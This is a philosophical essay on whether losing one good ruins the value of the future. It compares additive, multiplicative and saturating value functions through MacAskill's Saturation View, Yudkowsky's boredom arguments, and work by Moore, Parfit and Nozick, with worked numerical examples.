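Losing one good under some additive value functions seems worse than losing everything under a multiplicative one. Suppose value is a sum with one term for each good, and each term has diminishing returns. The loss from omitting a good then depends on how far its term falls as the amount of that good approaches zero.

With √x, the slope grows without limit as x approaches zero, but the total loss is finite, because going from a full supply to none takes the term from 1 to 0. The first hundredth of the supply provides a tenth of the good's value, or 63% under the steeper curve x^0.1. If returns diminish that steeply, a small amount of a good that nobody aimed at could preserve most of what the good contributes. For example, children may get some exercise at break in a school with no exercise on the timetable.

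With log x, the loss grows without limit as supply approaches zero. In base 10, each tenfold cut in supply lowers the value by one unit, so a good at a hundredth of its full supply has lost two units, and one at a millionth has lost six. The loss is also unlimited with −1/x and any other term based on an exponent of zero or below. This is why the plain sum had no finite figure in the last row of the first table. The constant-elasticity function ranks outcomes in the same order as these sums, but its outer exponent turns a sum of minus infinity into a value of zero.

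If one good is missing altogether, the world is infinitely bad when value is the sum of the goods' logarithms, but only worthless when value is their geometric mean. Suppose there are ten goods, with a full supply of each counted as 1. One option is a world with a millionth of the full supply of every good. The other is a full supply of everything, with one chance in a trillion that knowledge is missing altogether. Someone who sums base-10 logarithms must choose the first, since it is worth −60 and the second has an expected value of minus infinity. Someone who uses the geometric mean would choose the second, because the risk lowers its expected value by only a trillionth.

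The logarithmic preference also can't be placed on a scale of value defined by choices between gambles, because any gamble that includes an infinitely bad outcome is itself infinitely bad. Yudkowsky claims that some omissions leave a future almost worthless, which is much weaker than claiming that no risk of such a future is ever acceptable.

A common fix is to add a constant before taking the logarithm, so that the term stays finite at zero. UNDP does something similar when it measures inequality in schooling. Its measure is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary average, so a single person with no schooling would push it to its maximum of 1. To prevent this, UNDP adds one year to everyone's schooling. For two people with zero and eight years, this lowers measured inequality from 1 to 0.4, whereas adding a tenth of a year would lower it only to 0.78. The constant, though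 meant as a technical fix, largely determines how bad it is to have none of something, and the same would be true of a constant in a value function.

### The future as a product of five factors

The cases so far have had only one good missing or scarce, but a real future could fall short in several ways at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model of this to explain how a single flaw could remove much of the value of an otherwise great future. They suppose that the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and that each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

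With five factors, the expected value of the future is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. One future in a thousand is worth more than 0.48, which Moorhouse and MacAskill use here as the value of the best feasible future. Elsewhere they use a threshold of one in ten thousand, which gives 0.64 in this model.

Multiplying the five factors is only one way to combine them. The next table shows results for different ways of combining them, with the rest of the model unchanged and the best feasible future given its one-in-ten-thousand definition.

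| How the five factors combine | Expected value | Best feasible future | Chance of at least half the best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |
| Geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Minimum | 0.17 | 0.84 | 7% |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |

The geometric mean and the product rank every possible future in the same order and differ only in how they rank gambles. So the conclusion that hardly any futures come near the best requires a particular cardinal scale as well as the view that every factor is essential.

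### Why the product is harsher than the minimum

The product gives a lower value than the minimum because it counts every shortfall, not just the worst one. This is so even though min-like aggregation is the limiting case of complementarity in the constant-elasticity function. If all five factors are at 0.8, for example, the minimum is 0.8 and the product is 0.33. The two functions agree only when at least four factors are at 1 or when some factor is zero.

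Moorhouse and MacAskill give a list of six factors, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021. The 0.03 accounts for most of the loss, since the product would be 0.71 without it. In the five-factor model, a single factor seldom accounts for so much. Raising the lowest factor in every future to 1 would increase the expected value from 0.03 to only 0.13, because the other four factors would still usually be mediocre. The low expected value comes mostly from many moderate shortfalls multiplied together, so it is weak evidence that one missing value ruins an otherwise excellent future.

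### What would justify a plain product?

For some quantities, multiplying the components is clearly right. One example is the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to combine how long people live with how healthy they are. In *The Zero-Condition*, Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) show that value must be health quality multiplied by duration if preferences among gambles satisfy two conditions. The first is risk neutrality about duration, meaning that in any given state of health, ten years for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of five or fifteen. The second, the zero-condition, is that health makes no difference when duration is zero.

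The proof is short. Risk neutrality means that, for each state of health, value rises with duration in a straight line. The zero-condition means all these lines start from the same point. If we set the value at that point to zero, the value of any life is its duration times the slope of its line, and the slope depends only on health.

If people are not risk-neutral about duration, the lines become curves. If people also make the same choices among gambles on duration whatever their health, value is still a product, but a curved function of duration replaces duration itself. Miyamoto and colleagues consider this version more realistic. Like the geometric mean, it has diminishing returns within one factor and multiplies the factors together.

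The zero-condition can't fail for health and duration, because zero years in good health and zero years in bad health are the same outcome. The same reasoning covers one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the utilitarian view that multiplies the number of beings by their average welfare. With no beings, there is no welfare to compare. But the reasoning does not extend to happiness, autonomy and diversity, because someone could reasonably prefer a happy world without autonomy to a miserable world without autonomy. Multiplying these goods together requires a separate argument that each of them is essential.

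Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two analogies. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as one would expect if it were the product of many causes, so people who do well on every cause end up far richer than people who do well on most. But wealth is a single good, so this is weak evidence of how several final goods combine. The second analogy is closer. Someone whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression may be nearer in wellbeing to an average person than to those with the best lives. This plausibly describes a large loss, but not a total one, since most people's lives are far from worthless. An additive function with a heavy weight on pain could explain it just as well.

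Multiplying factors together can also give strange results when factors can be negative. Miyamoto and colleagues think a negative factor makes sense for health, because extra years in a state worse than death make things worse. But in a model with five factors, two negative ones would multiply to a positive. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this problem by keeping every factor between 0 and 1, so their model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

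### Independence, uniformity and the number of factors

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the opposite extreme, in which all five factors always have the same value. The expected product is then 1/6 instead of 1/32, more than five times as high, although no factor has improved on average. This is because complementarity makes all-or-nothing gambles preferable. Perfect correlation also raises the expected minimum from 0.17 to 0.50 and the expected geometric mean from 0.40 to 0.50, but leaves the expected average at 0.50.

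MacAskill draws the uncomfortable implication that a single decision-maker who might get everything right could be better, in expectation, than many who would almost certainly get some things right and others wrong. This could hold even if the single decision-maker did slightly worse on each issue. He warns that centralised power has a terrible record and that the argument needs careful handling.

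It is hard to judge how closely real factors move together. A wise and careful society would probably do well on several at once, which suggests a positive correlation. But goods that compete for the same resources may move in opposite directions. If one factor is always 1 minus another, their expected product is 1/6, compared with 1/4 if they were independent.

By contrast, the assumption that each factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1 matters less than it appears to, because the expected product of independent factors is the product of their averages. Five factors fixed at 0.5 would have the same expected product of 0.03, and so would five factors each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. If the average were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the expected product would be 0.24, and at 0.9 it would be 0.59.

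An average factor of 0.5 is also a stronger assumption than it sounds, because in a plain product it means that a typical shortfall in one good halves the value of the whole future. If the supply of each good is spread evenly between 0 and 1 but its factor is the square root of the supply, the average factor is two thirds and the expected value of the future is 0.13. With the fifth root, the expected value is 0.40, the same as for the geometric mean. Diminishing returns within each good can therefore raise the model's expected value more than tenfold, even though every good remains essential.

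The expected value depends heavily on the number of factors, and there is no obvious way to choose that number. If the factors are independent and each averages 0.5, the expected value is 0.125 with three factors, about 0.001 with ten, and about one in a million with twenty. Someone who splits happiness into joy and contentment, and treats each as an independent factor with an average of 0.5, halves the expected value of the future without learning anything about it. The two new factors would need averages of about 0.71 to leave the expected value unchanged.

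## Boredom: a world of repeats under each account

Complementarity and diminishing returns can each explain why a future that replays one excellent experience for ever seems so bad. Novelty may be an essential complement to other goods, so that nothing else has any value without it. Or each kind of experience may have diminishing returns, so that the billionth replay adds almost nothing. The two explanations imply different values for the replay world, and for repeats in a world that already has plenty of variety.

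### Which repetitions are boring

Yudkowsky lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would harm the future most. But he doesn't think all repetition is bad. People breathe the same way for decades, and nobody should want to tire of it. Nor should a scientist tire of changing her beliefs in response to evidence.

Yudkowsky proposes that repetition is fine at the lowest level, where processes such as breathing and cell division support everything else, and at the highest level, where a stable habit such as thinking leaves room for endless different thoughts. Novelty matters in between, at the level of what someone does with a day. Replaying one stage of a video game forever is boring in this sense, even if the pixels change colour slightly each time. To a first approximation, he calls something novel if it has a learnable element that earlier insights don't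 cover.

In *Complex Novelty*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who alters his own mind so that carving table legs satisfies him completely. Peer has carved 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one, if there were something to learn from it, but Peer's last table leg taught him nothing new.

Rubik's Cube is a milder example of repetition. Someone solving a first cube may discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second scramble or a larger cube then offers less to discover, because the solver has already learned much of what it could teach them. In economic terms, each kind of puzzle has diminishing returns, and similar puzzles are substitutes. This doesn't make novelty a precondition for the value of everything else, but Yudkowsky's claim that the replay world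 is worthless seems to require that it be one.

### Novelty as a multiplier

To make novelty essential, let the value of a world be its total welfare, W, multiplied by a novelty score, N:

V = N × W.

One simple score is 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of kinds of experience that exist. The score is 0 for one kind, 0.89 for nine and 0.999 for a thousand. The replay world has one kind, so its value on this score is 0, no matter how good the experience is or how often it repeats.

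But a universe in which someone has the experience once also contains only one kind of experience, so it too is worth nothing. That is hard to believe, and Yudkowsky himself has said people would find the replayed moment worthwhile if it happened once. Raising the score for a single kind above zero gives the first playing some value, but then every repeat counts as much as the first, and a long enough replay can be worth any amount.

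A third option is to let N be the share of experiences that are the first of their kind. If every experience has a welfare of 1, then N × W is the number of kinds, so repeats don't change it. This gives a sensible answer about the first playing, but only because the multiplier has become an extreme form of diminishing returns.

### Diminishing returns within each kind

MacAskill, working with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, develops the other explanation in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory of how to compare whole populations. (Forethought is the research organisation that published it.) He begins with two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill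 finds Variety better, yet two widely accepted principles imply the opposite:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same individuals, and everyone is at least as well off in one of them and someone is better off, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety has three people, with welfare of 8, 9 and 10. If everyone were raised to 10 while their lives stayed as different as before, the result would be better than Variety, by Pareto. A world with three copies of the best life also has welfare of 10, 10 and 10, so by Anonymity it is as good as the improved world, and therefore better than Variety.

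Anyone who judges worlds only by welfare levels must accept this conclusion or refuse to compare the two. MacAskill expects people to face this choice in practice if they can build digital minds and copy them exactly, since the most efficient use of resources would then be to repeat a single design. He keeps Pareto and Anonymity only for comparisons between worlds with the same kinds of experience.

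His alternative places every possible kind of experience, which he calls a type, on a map where similar types are close together. An experience's type does not include how good it is. Each good experience adds intensity to its point on the map, in proportion to its welfare, and usually adds some to nearby points. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling then converts the intensity at each point into value, and the world's value is the total over the map. Bad experiences have a separate tally, which is subtracted.

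For a worked example, the Forethought draft has a map of nine cells in a three-by-three grid and the curve

x / (x + 1).

On this curve, the first unit of intensity in a cell is worth 0.5, three units are worth 0.75 and ninety-nine are worth 0.99. The outer eight cells hold types of experience that can be very good or very bad, while the centre holds experiences that hardly matter either way. An experience in an outer cell divides its intensity equally among that cell and its neighbours, including diagonal ones. A type in the middle of a side reaches six cells, so a world containing only that type is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

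With 900 units of welfare, the best monoculture is worth 5.96, about two thirds of the 8.90 from an even spread over the outer eight types. That hardly supports the claim that repeats ruin a future, but the monoculture's value is this high only because the map is very small and the repeated type reaches six of its nine cells. MacAskill thinks the real map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each type reaching a tiny part of it.

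The effect is much larger if intensity does not spread between types at all. If all 900 units are in one type, the value is 900/901, or almost 1. If they are spread evenly over nine types, each type is worth 100/101, for a total of 8.91. If they are spread evenly over a thousand types, each gets only 0.9 units, but the total is 474. The replay is therefore worth about 11% as much as the varied world with nine types, and about 0.2% as much as the one with a thousand.

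One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why the curve should have a ceiling, since a logarithm has diminishing returns without one. For the replay world, the ceiling matters less than the number of types.

| Value of x units of one type | Share of value the replay keeps, against nine types | Against a thousand types |
|---|---|---|
| x/(x + 1) | 11% | 0.2% |
| log(1 + x) | 16% | 1.1% |
| √x | 33% | 3.2% |

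These functions add up the value of each type, with no complementarity between types, so diminishing returns alone can be enough to lose nearly all of the possible value. This is consistent with the earlier result that a plain sum of ten goods loses only 10% when one is missing, because that calculation left the other nine goods in full supply. Here, omitting one item, boredom, from the maximiser's goals leaves 999 of the thousand types out of the world.

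### How much is left in absolute terms

The replay loses so much only because 900 units is far past the point where more welfare of one type adds much value. With a single unit of welfare, the replay would be worth 0.5 and a spread over a thousand types just under 1. How bad repetition is depends on how quickly the returns to copies diminish. MacAskill thinks they diminish very slowly at first, and says in a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much as the first.

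In the draft, he suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the ceiling for one type. On the curve x/(x + 1), the ceiling is worth that many times as much as the first copy. A replay that came close to the ceiling would be as good as about 10³⁶ excellent lives, all different. It could still be a negligible share of what was possible, but it wouldn't be worthless in Yudkowsky's sense of a future whose loss we wouldn't mourn.

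MacAskill argues from the relative loss that, if the Saturation View is roughly right, an ideal future is a very narrow target, because even a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could cover only a small part of the map. His example is a future with a great range of lives derived from human ones but no alien or inhuman forms of life. Few people would regard that as a catastrophe. The view makes it harder to reach most of the possible value, but it also makes many of the failures quite good.

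### Adding repeats to a varied world

The replay world is far worse than a varied one under both the multiplier and the curve. The two give different results for a region of repeats next to a civilisation that is already varied. Suppose nine types have 100 units of welfare each, and someone adds 900 more units of one type.

The next table uses two versions of the multiplier. The first multiplies total welfare by the score 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of types. The second multiplies average welfare, assumed to be 1, by the chance that two randomly chosen units of welfare come from different types. Numbers are comparable only within a row.

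| How novelty counts | 900 units of one type | 100 units of each of nine types | The nine types, plus 900 more units of one | 900 units of one type, plus 1 of each of eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare × score for number of types | 0 | 800 | 1,600 | 807 |
| Average welfare × score for mixture | 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Sum of x/(x + 1) over types | 1.00 | 8.91 | 8.92 | 5.00 |

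If novelty multiplies total welfare and depends on the number of types, adding the repeats to the varied world doubles its value, although the repeats would be worth nothing alone. In the last column, adding eight units of other experiences to the replay world raises its value from 0 to 807. If novelty instead depends on the mixture and multiplies average welfare, adding the repeats lowers the varied world's value by a quarter, even though they are excellent experiences and take nothing away from anybody else.

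Under diminishing returns, the repeats add about 0.1%. That seems closest to how most people who dislike the replay world would react to such a region. They would probably see it as a waste of resources that could have gone to something else, but not as making the civilisation next door less valuable. Few of them would say that the neighbours' variety gives the repeats their full worth. This is some evidence that diminishing returns explain the badness of repetition better than essentiality does, though someone who thinks every happy experience counts in full will reject both.

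The two ideas are less separate when we describe a world only by its total welfare and its number of types. If welfare W is spread evenly over k types, the sum of x/(x + 1) comes to

V = kW / (W + k).

Adding 100 units of welfare to 900 raises value by about 0.0001 with one type, 0.009 with nine and 26 with a thousand. More types make extra welfare more valuable, so quantity and variety are complements by the definition used here. Yet the types themselves are independent, and they become substitutes if their intensities overlap on the map. We see complementarity if we treat variety as a separate good, but not if we treat it as a description of how many goods there are. The second treatment is more accurate for the region of repeats, because the extra welfare there is not spread evenly across types and gains nothing from the other types.

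### Is variety good only for those who enjoy it?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting in Forethought's newsletter, thinks Homogeneity is obviously better because moving to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody benefits from the variety. He quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that the question about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *The Saturation View* suspects that we count boredom twice, because we imagine being bored in a homogeneous world when the stated welfare levels already include any harm from boredom.

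MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not benefits to individuals. Anyone who thinks that art or knowledge has value beyond its effect on welfare makes the same kind of claim. This fairly defends the view's consistency, but it gives someone who values only welfare no reason to change their mind.

MacAskill has more to say to that person when he asks about a single life. Suppose you could live for an enormously long time without ever getting bored, and could either repeat the best possible moment or have a wide range of wonderful ones. He thinks most people would choose the range. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, the same preference should apply across lives.

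A commenter on the version of *The Saturation View* posted to the discussion site LessWrong sets up the choice differently. Offered an amazing experience or a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either, this person would pick the better one each time. The two answers are consistent, because someone may always prefer the best moment when choosing one at a time and still want variety when planning a whole life. But then the analogy helps MacAskill only if we should judge the universe as we judge a whole life. Another LessWrong commenter doubts this, because we may not care about the shape of a universe in the way we care about the shape of a life.

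In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He expects us to prefer reefs, rainforests and thinking beings to a planet of microbes, and beings who disagree to beings who share all their opinions. The planet's isolation rules out any benefit to us as spectators, but its inhabitants may still have better lives if they can enjoy one another's differences. The thought experiment is therefore weaker evidence that variety across equally happy lives is valuable.

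The size of the repeated unit also affects these judgements. One reader of MacAskill's replies points out that good relationships may require people who differ, so the best world may have to repeat whole communities. This reader finds endless copies of an improved Earth much less disturbing than endless copies of one happy person. A reader of the newsletter makes a similar point about a single life that already contains friendship, scholarship, art and athletic success. Much of the horror of the replay may come from how little the repeated experience contains.

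If variety matters only through welfare, Yudkowsky's example is much less persuasive. The beings in the replay world don't get bored or miss anything, so on this view the value of their world depends only on their welfare. A maximiser that understood welfare correctly could leave out boredom without harming them in any way they would feel.

### Would a capable agent explore anyway?

Some critics of Yudkowsky argue that boredom doesn't need to be built into an agent's goals, because any capable agent will acquire something like it. An agent that always does the same thing may miss a better option, so it has a reason to try new things, whatever its goals are.

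Yudkowsky replies that exploration of this kind ends. A paperclip maximiser would at first spend resources on finding better ways to make paperclips. As further search became less rewarding, it would spend less on search and more on production, using the best method it had found. Suppose an agent has a million evenings and a hundred ways to spend each one. If one trial is enough to judge an option, it can test them all in a hundred evenings and repeat the best one for the remaining 999,900, or 99.99% of its time.

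More search would be worthwhile if the options kept changing or if a single trial gave only a rough idea of an option's quality. Competition between agents might also keep changing their surroundings, so that they keep learning. But that would give them a reason to vary their methods, not to want varied results. For example, a gold-mining machine might try many ways of finding gold without ever getting bored of digging it up.

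### Static, coloured pixels and the digits of pi

Novelty is easy to produce if its content doesn't matter. A screen of random static never shows the same picture twice, and every stretch of the digits of pi is a new calculation. *Complex Novelty* describes someone who has exhausted all deep mathematics and now delights in discovering that 845 times 109 is 92,105. A commenter on the essay suggests spending a year contemplating the number 1, then a year on 2, and so on forever.

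Yudkowsky's learning standard deals with most of these cases. There is nothing to learn from static because no picture helps to predict the next. A program rewarded for encountering what it failed to predict can get stuck watching static, which machine learning researchers call the noisy-TV problem. The digits of pi fail for the opposite reason, since someone who knows a rule for producing them gains no further insight from the next thousand.

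But the standard may exclude too much. Many people bowl every week or play the same racing game thousands of times, and a commenter on *Complex Novelty* knows a mathematics professor who happily makes one archery bow after another. Perhaps they are still learning something subtle each time. If not, things other than learning can also make repetition worthwhile.

On the Saturation View, experiences with only trivial differences are close together on the map. Changing the colour of a background object barely moves an experience, so the new version is subject to the same diminishing returns as an exact copy. MacAskill contrasts this with the theory that identical experiences are a single experience. On that theory, a perfect copy adds nothing, but a copy with one altered shade adds almost the full value again, so the best future could consist of nearly identical lives.

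An agent can therefore value variety as much as we do and still produce a replay world, if it judges sameness differently. Suppose a maximiser uses the curve x/(x + 1) and counts a thousand shades of one experience as a thousand types. It spreads 900 units of welfare over them and reaches a value of 474 by its own count. An evaluator who sees a single type gives the same world a value of 1. The maximiser gives variety enough weight but draws the boundaries between types in the wrong places, and the evaluator loses as much as if it had left out boredom altogether. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with this kind of boredom, whose civilisation would look to us like the same thing over and over.

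### Choosing the map

The Saturation View's implications depend on which experiences count as similar. MacAskill's draft presents types, distances and its other mathematical structures as chosen to give a plausible theory, and he does not claim to have discovered the similarities from independent facts. Cosmos Institute's essay *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that this map of similarity is built to match its makers' moral intuitions.

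To avoid the conclusion that enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of excellent ones, MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the map's value, however many there are. A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* calls this assumption ad hoc and sees no reason why barely good lives could not be more varied than excellent ones.

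MacAskill has two replies. The first is that the map should represent only variety worth having, so we can legitimately use our considered moral judgements to draw it. The second is that some types, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, may not exist in barely good forms, while it is hard to think of types that exist only in barely good ones. The second reply at least gives a reason that does not depend on the conclusion he wants.

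How much a replay loses depends on the number of types, and no experiment can settle that number. The freedom to choose the map therefore weakens any precise claim about the loss. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky argues that the range of worthwhile challenges grows as minds do, which gives some reason to favour large numbers. But a long list of possible challenges doesn't establish how different two of them must be to count separately.

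### Lives on the far side of the universe

On the curve x/(x + 1), the first unit of welfare in a region of the map adds 0.5 to the region's value, and the hundredth adds only about 0.0001. So the value of a happy life depends on how many similar lives exist elsewhere, including in ancient Egypt or in galaxies we will never observe. One reader of the Forethought newsletter, who has an identical twin with an eerily similar life, asks whether he therefore has less moral worth than other people.

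MacAskill accepts some dependence of this kind, because variety is a relation between lives, but he limits it in two ways. First, if each life reaches only a tiny part of the map, most populations do not overlap, and their values add up. Second, the curve could stay nearly straight until a region is close to full. With the curve x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), for example, value at the halfway point is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line. Twins with very similar lives overlap even if each life reaches little of the map, but they lose almost no value by being alike if the curve is nearly straight.

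A very large universe makes the problem harder, since it may contain enormous numbers of every kind of life. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that practical arguments that seem to require additive value, including arguments for preventing extinction, may succeed without it. A small stretch of a curve is almost straight, so we could still add up the effects of our choices when the changes are small. But an extra life of a common type would add less value than one of a rare type, and we do not know which types are common in distant galaxies. In an infinite universe that already contains unlimited amounts of every type, the simplest version of the view implies that no good act makes any difference. MacAskill prefers a version that uses infinitely small differences in value to break such ties.

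Suffering raises the same difficulty more sharply. If bad experiences also have diminishing returns, one more case of torture hardly matters in a world that already has enough similar torture, though it is just as bad for the victim. MacAskill considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He could let suffering add up without limit, but he thinks this would make tiny risks of enormous suffering outweigh almost everything else.

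Distant lives also affect how bad it would be to lose boredom. Suppose we have 900 units of welfare to distribute among nine types that don't overlap. In an otherwise empty universe, replaying one type instead of spreading the welfare evenly reduces total value by 7.9 out of a possible 9. If distant civilisations already have 99 units of each type, the same choice reduces it by only 0.036.

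## Whether the main human goods need one another

Diminishing returns within each kind of experience explain most of what seems wrong with endless repetition, so boredom gives little support to the idea that some values are essential. Happiness, knowledge, friendship and autonomy may give more. There is an old philosophical case that at least some of these goods are worth little without the others, and it can be set out in three steps:

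1. Some goods have no value alone, but add a lot alongside other goods.
2. So the value of a whole is not the sum of what its parts would be worth alone.
3. So losing one good can destroy most of the value.

The trouble is the word "can". Suppose happiness h and knowledge k each run from 0 to 1, and

V = h(1 + k).

Value is not a sum in this example, because knowledge is worth nothing without happiness. Yet a world with full happiness and no knowledge still has half the maximum value, 1 out of 2, while a world with no happiness has none. To infer how fragile value is from the dependence among goods, we need to know which goods depend on which, and how strongly.

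### Organic unities

G. E. Moore gives the classic statement of the second step in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He calls a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, and most people would say none. Awareness alone doesn't seem to be worth much either, since people are aware of dull things all day. But Moore thinks awareness of beauty has great value.

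If unseen beauty and awareness of something dull were each worth 1, and awareness of beauty were worth 100, losing either part would leave 1% of the value. Moore gives no such figures, but the fragility claim requires this pattern.

However, organic unity is a broader idea than complementarity. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives other standard examples, such as pleasure at someone else's suffering. Pleasure is normally good, but adding it to the suffering seems to make things no better, and perhaps worse. Someone could accept this example and still think that the values of friendship and knowledge simply add together.

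Heathwood also reports the suspicion that people who prefer variety are really objecting to boredom, and a similar suspicion applies to other goods. A life without friends may seem terrible mainly because friendless people tend to be unhappy. To find out whether happiness is worth less without friendship, we have to imagine a person without friends who is just as happy as someone with them, and it is hard to be sure we have imagined this properly.

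### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988) makes a related argument in *The additive fallacy*, criticising a way people use comparisons to discover what matters. The philosopher James Rachels had reasoned this way about killing. In one case, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones arrives intending to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

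As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan objects that this inference assumes each factor adds a fixed amount to an act's moral status. If that were so, one well-matched pair of cases would show what a factor contributes in every case. But another equally well-matched pair might make killing seem far worse than letting die, and the same reasoning would then lead to a contradiction. Kagan also asks why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied.

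His subject is the morality of acts, but the same mistake is possible about goods. Compare two lives without any joy, one full of knowledge and the other ignorant. If they seem equally empty, it doesn't follow that knowledge adds nothing to a joyful life. This rules out one bad argument for simply adding goods together, but it isn't a good argument for multiplying them. If h is joy and k is knowledge, V = h(1 + k) and V = hk both give the two joyless lives a value of zero, but only hk makes knowledge necessary for a life to have any value.

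### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is happy. Their opponents say that other things, such as knowledge, rational activity, love and the awareness of beauty, are good for people whether or not they want them. Derek Parfit thinks some philosophers became hedonists by asking whether these things would be good for someone who got no enjoyment from them and had no wish for them to continue. They answered no, and concluded that all the value must lie in the enjoyment.

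In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) replies that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps enjoyment and worthwhile activity each have "little or no value" without the other, and what is good for people is to have both. Each side would then have mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one. Parfit considers this theory worth considering but doesn't commit himself to it.

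His suggestion makes enjoyment essential, but not each item on the list. Suppose a person has an amount aᵢ of each of four worthwhile things and wants each one with strength wᵢ, all on scales from 0 to 1. A simple version of the theory is

V = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄) / 4.

Someone who loses beauty but keeps and enjoys the other three still has 75% of the value, while someone who stops wanting any of them has none of it. Someone who has all four but cares only about counting blades of grass, an example Parfit takes from John Rawls, also has none. This person has plenty of enjoyment and many worthwhile things, but does not enjoy the worthwhile things. Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, defends a view of this type on which the person must also believe that what they enjoy is good.

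The theory is weakest on simple pleasures. A warm bath seems good for someone even if it involves no knowledge, love or beauty. Parfit says only that pleasure in *many* other kinds of thing has no value, which allows the bath to be good but also weakens the claim that pleasure needs a worthwhile object. He also mentions that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. This suggests that worthwhile activity can have value without pleasant feelings, though the case fits Parfit's formula, because Freud strongly wanted to think.

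### Can value still be a sum?

Some philosophers maintain that value is additive by changing which things they add up. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, provided that we first identify what ultimately has value. If someone wants to be rich and famous but cares nothing for wealth or fame alone, we should count the combination. Heathwood describes a similar proposal, on which "being pleased" is too incomplete to have any value unless it includes what the person is pleased about.

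This works for Parfit's theory, since the formula above is a sum of four goods, namely enjoyed knowledge, enjoyed activity, enjoyed love and enjoyed beauty. But a world without enjoyment still has no value, because it contains none of the four. So the fragility claim doesn't need the second step of the argument, because a single omission can remove every good even when value is additive over the right list of goods.

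The proposal also makes it harder to test goods one at a time. Moore tried to find out what a thing is worth by imagining it in isolation, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* discusses this method as part of a case against his principle. It isn't obvious what knowledge would be apart from anyone's attitude to it, and if we can't imagine that, we can't learn much by asking how good it would be.

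### Preconditions and ingredients

Moore separates two ways in which a good can require something else. It can require a means, as a happy life requires food. If people could live without eating, the same happy life would be just as good without food. A good can also require one of its own parts, as awareness of beauty requires awareness. Without that part, the thing we valued could not exist, whatever the laws of nature.

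Many things people would call indispensable are means to other goods, and leaving them out of an agent's final aims may do no harm. An agent that cares about happiness but not about food will still supply food as long as happy people need to eat. It has no such reason to supply something that is good in itself but missing from its aims.

Among the parts, there is a further difference between a precondition, without which nothing else counts, and an ingredient, which is one good among several. Consciousness may be a precondition. Let c be 1 if there is consciousness and 0 if there isn't, and let f, k and b be the amounts of friendship, knowledge and beauty:

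V = c(f + k + b).

V is 0 without consciousness, whereas a world without friendship but with one unit of each of the other goods is still worth 2 out of 3. Consciousness may also work more like a switch than an ordinary good, so that nobody would want more of it once it is on.

Yudkowsky's third thought experiment is the most convincing of the three because it removes consciousness. Most people will agree that a universe of discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them has little value. But their agreement is no evidence about friendship, autonomy, or boredom, because someone who thinks only happiness matters would agree too. Even Moore does not treat consciousness as a strict precondition for value, since he grants unseen beauty a little value.

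### The experience machine

Contact with reality is harder to classify. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that gives people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. Someone floating in its tank might believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse. If you would refuse, something matters to you besides how your life feels from the inside.

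Refusing to enter the experience machine shows that life in it is worse than real life, but not how much worse. To measure the difference, suppose you must choose between a blissful life in the machine and a gamble that gives you an equally blissful real life with probability p and immediate painless death otherwise. If contact with reality is essential, life in the machine is worth no more than death, so you should prefer the gamble even if p is 1%. Probably few people would accept a 99% chance of death over a blissful life in the machine.

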